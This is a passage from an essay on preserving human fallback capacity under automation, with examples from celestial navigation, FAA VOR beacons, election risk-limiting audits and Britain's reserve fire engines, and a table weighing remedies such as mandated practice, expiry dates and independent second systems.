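The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in 2006, because GPS was so much better. It brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy restored it for students in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The training requires teaching time and sextants, which cost little compared with a second satellite system. A sextant gives a position to within a mile or two, which is good enough in mid-ocean but not in a harbour. Students are tested, but passing at college doesn't show that an officer could do it years later, under attack. The Navy could also find teachers easily, because international rules had continued to require merchant officers to learn the skill.

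The FAA is reducing its network of older navigation beacons from about 900 to about 590 by 2030 instead of closing it. Pilots use these ground-based radio beacons, called VORs, to work out their direction from a known point. The FAA chose which ones to keep so that a plane that loses GPS almost anywhere over the mainland can navigate to an airport within 100 nautical miles and land without GPS. Taxes on tickets and fuel pay for most of this.

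The FAA regularly tests this fallback by flying planes to check the beacons, and pilots who want to rely on a VOR receiver in cloud must have checked it within the past 30 days. In January 2022 a stray signal disrupted GPS around Denver for about 33 hours, and aircraft used other navigation aids without an accident. The weak point is that planes with certain GPS receivers don't have to carry a VOR receiver. The United States closed Loran-C completely and is still trying to replace it, so keeping two-thirds of the beacons looks like the better approach.

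Election officials keep some human counting by checking the machines. California, which banned most full hand counts in 2023, still makes counties hand-count the ballots from 1% of precincts, chosen at random. Some states use a method that adjusts the sample to the result. For a race between two candidates, the number of randomly chosen ballots that people need to examine is roughly

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

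- n is the number of ballots.
- α (alpha) is the largest acceptable chance of approving a wrong winner.
- m is the winner's lead as a share of the votes.

At a 5% risk limit, auditors need to check about 600 ballots when the lead is 10 percentage points and about 15,000 when it is 2 points, almost regardless of how many people voted. A small team can therefore check a very large machine count unless the result is close.

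In Georgia's 2020 presidential race, the winner led by about a quarter of a point. At that margin the formula gives nearly a million ballots, and officials decided it would be simpler to count all 5 million by hand. Counties finished in less than a week, found several thousand ballots that the first count had left out, and confirmed the winner. This is good evidence that officials can expand a human count quickly, although they counted only one race, and a full ballot can have dozens. Counties pay most of the cost.

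### Comparing the remedies

Each of these remedies works on a different part of the ratchet:

| Remedy | Step it can block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right to a human alternative | Companies stop offering a human service | Higher prices, and more errors if people do worse than the machine |
| Required practice | Skills fade | Staff time, and more errors if people practise on real cases |
| Expiry dates on mandates | A duty to use the machine becomes permanent | Repeated reviews and uncertainty for companies |
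| Funded reserve | The fallback disappears | Wages, equipment and errors during practice |
| Independent second system | One fault stops every machine | Building and maintaining a system that may seldom be needed |

The best-known statement of a right to a human alternative is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in 2022. The Blueprint, which never had legal force, proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a person, "where appropriate". Such a right suits medicine better than driving, because a patient who insists on a human doctor mostly risks her own health, while a person who insists on driving also endangers others. It also makes the size of the human workforce depend on how many people happen to opt out. In the earlier example of a hospital with 5,000 cases a year, a 2% opt-out rate would give human doctors 100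 cases, enough to keep one doctor in practice. The Amsterdam ruling shows that courts can enforce a right to human review, but there is little evidence that such a right preserves a profession.

The evidence for required practice is stronger, at least in aviation, where recent practice predicts how well pilots fly by hand. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly manually with unreliable speed readings, the problem that the crew of Air France flight 447 failed to manage. The training takes time and money but puts no passengers at risk. Where simulators are less realistic, as in much of medicine, people have to practise on real cases and will make some extra mistakes.

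An expiry date forces legislators to decide again, as Utah must do with its AI prescribing pilots, though they may not really reconsider the rule. The US ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, but Congress repeatedly extended the temporary surveillance powers it passed after the September 2001 attacks. The date also has to come early enough. If 6% of a city's capable drivers stop driving each year and nobody replaces them, 54% are left after ten years and 29% after twenty. A twenty-year mandate could expire when too few capable drivers are left for the change in law to matter. Expiry dates would also be useful for rules that require people, because such rules can remain in force after the reasons for them are gone, as the ones for elevator operators may have.

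A funded reserve can work even with old equipment. Britain kept hundreds of 1950s fire engines in storage for emergencies, and in 2002 about 19,000 military personnel used them to cover a national firefighters' strike. The engines were slow and the crews had far less training than the firefighters, so the service was worse than usual but much better than none. The government sold the engines a few years later. As in the earlier example, people die if a reserve's members practise on the public, so a city should use the reserve only for urgent jobs.

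A second machine avoids those deaths, but it may fail on the same cases as the first. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write the same program and ran each version a million times. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Modern AI systems also share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one set of questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A buyer should therefore test two systems for shared failures before paying for the second one.

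These remedies would do little for people's bargaining power unless a very large number of customers insisted on human service. The rejected California bills might have done more, though they were weak as a safety measure. If no truck could legally move without an operator, tens of thousands of operators could stop the state's freight by going on strike, even if most of them had forgotten how to drive. But customers would pay nearly $1 a mile for that power, and the operators could use it to defend their own jobs just as easily as to defend anyone else's interests.
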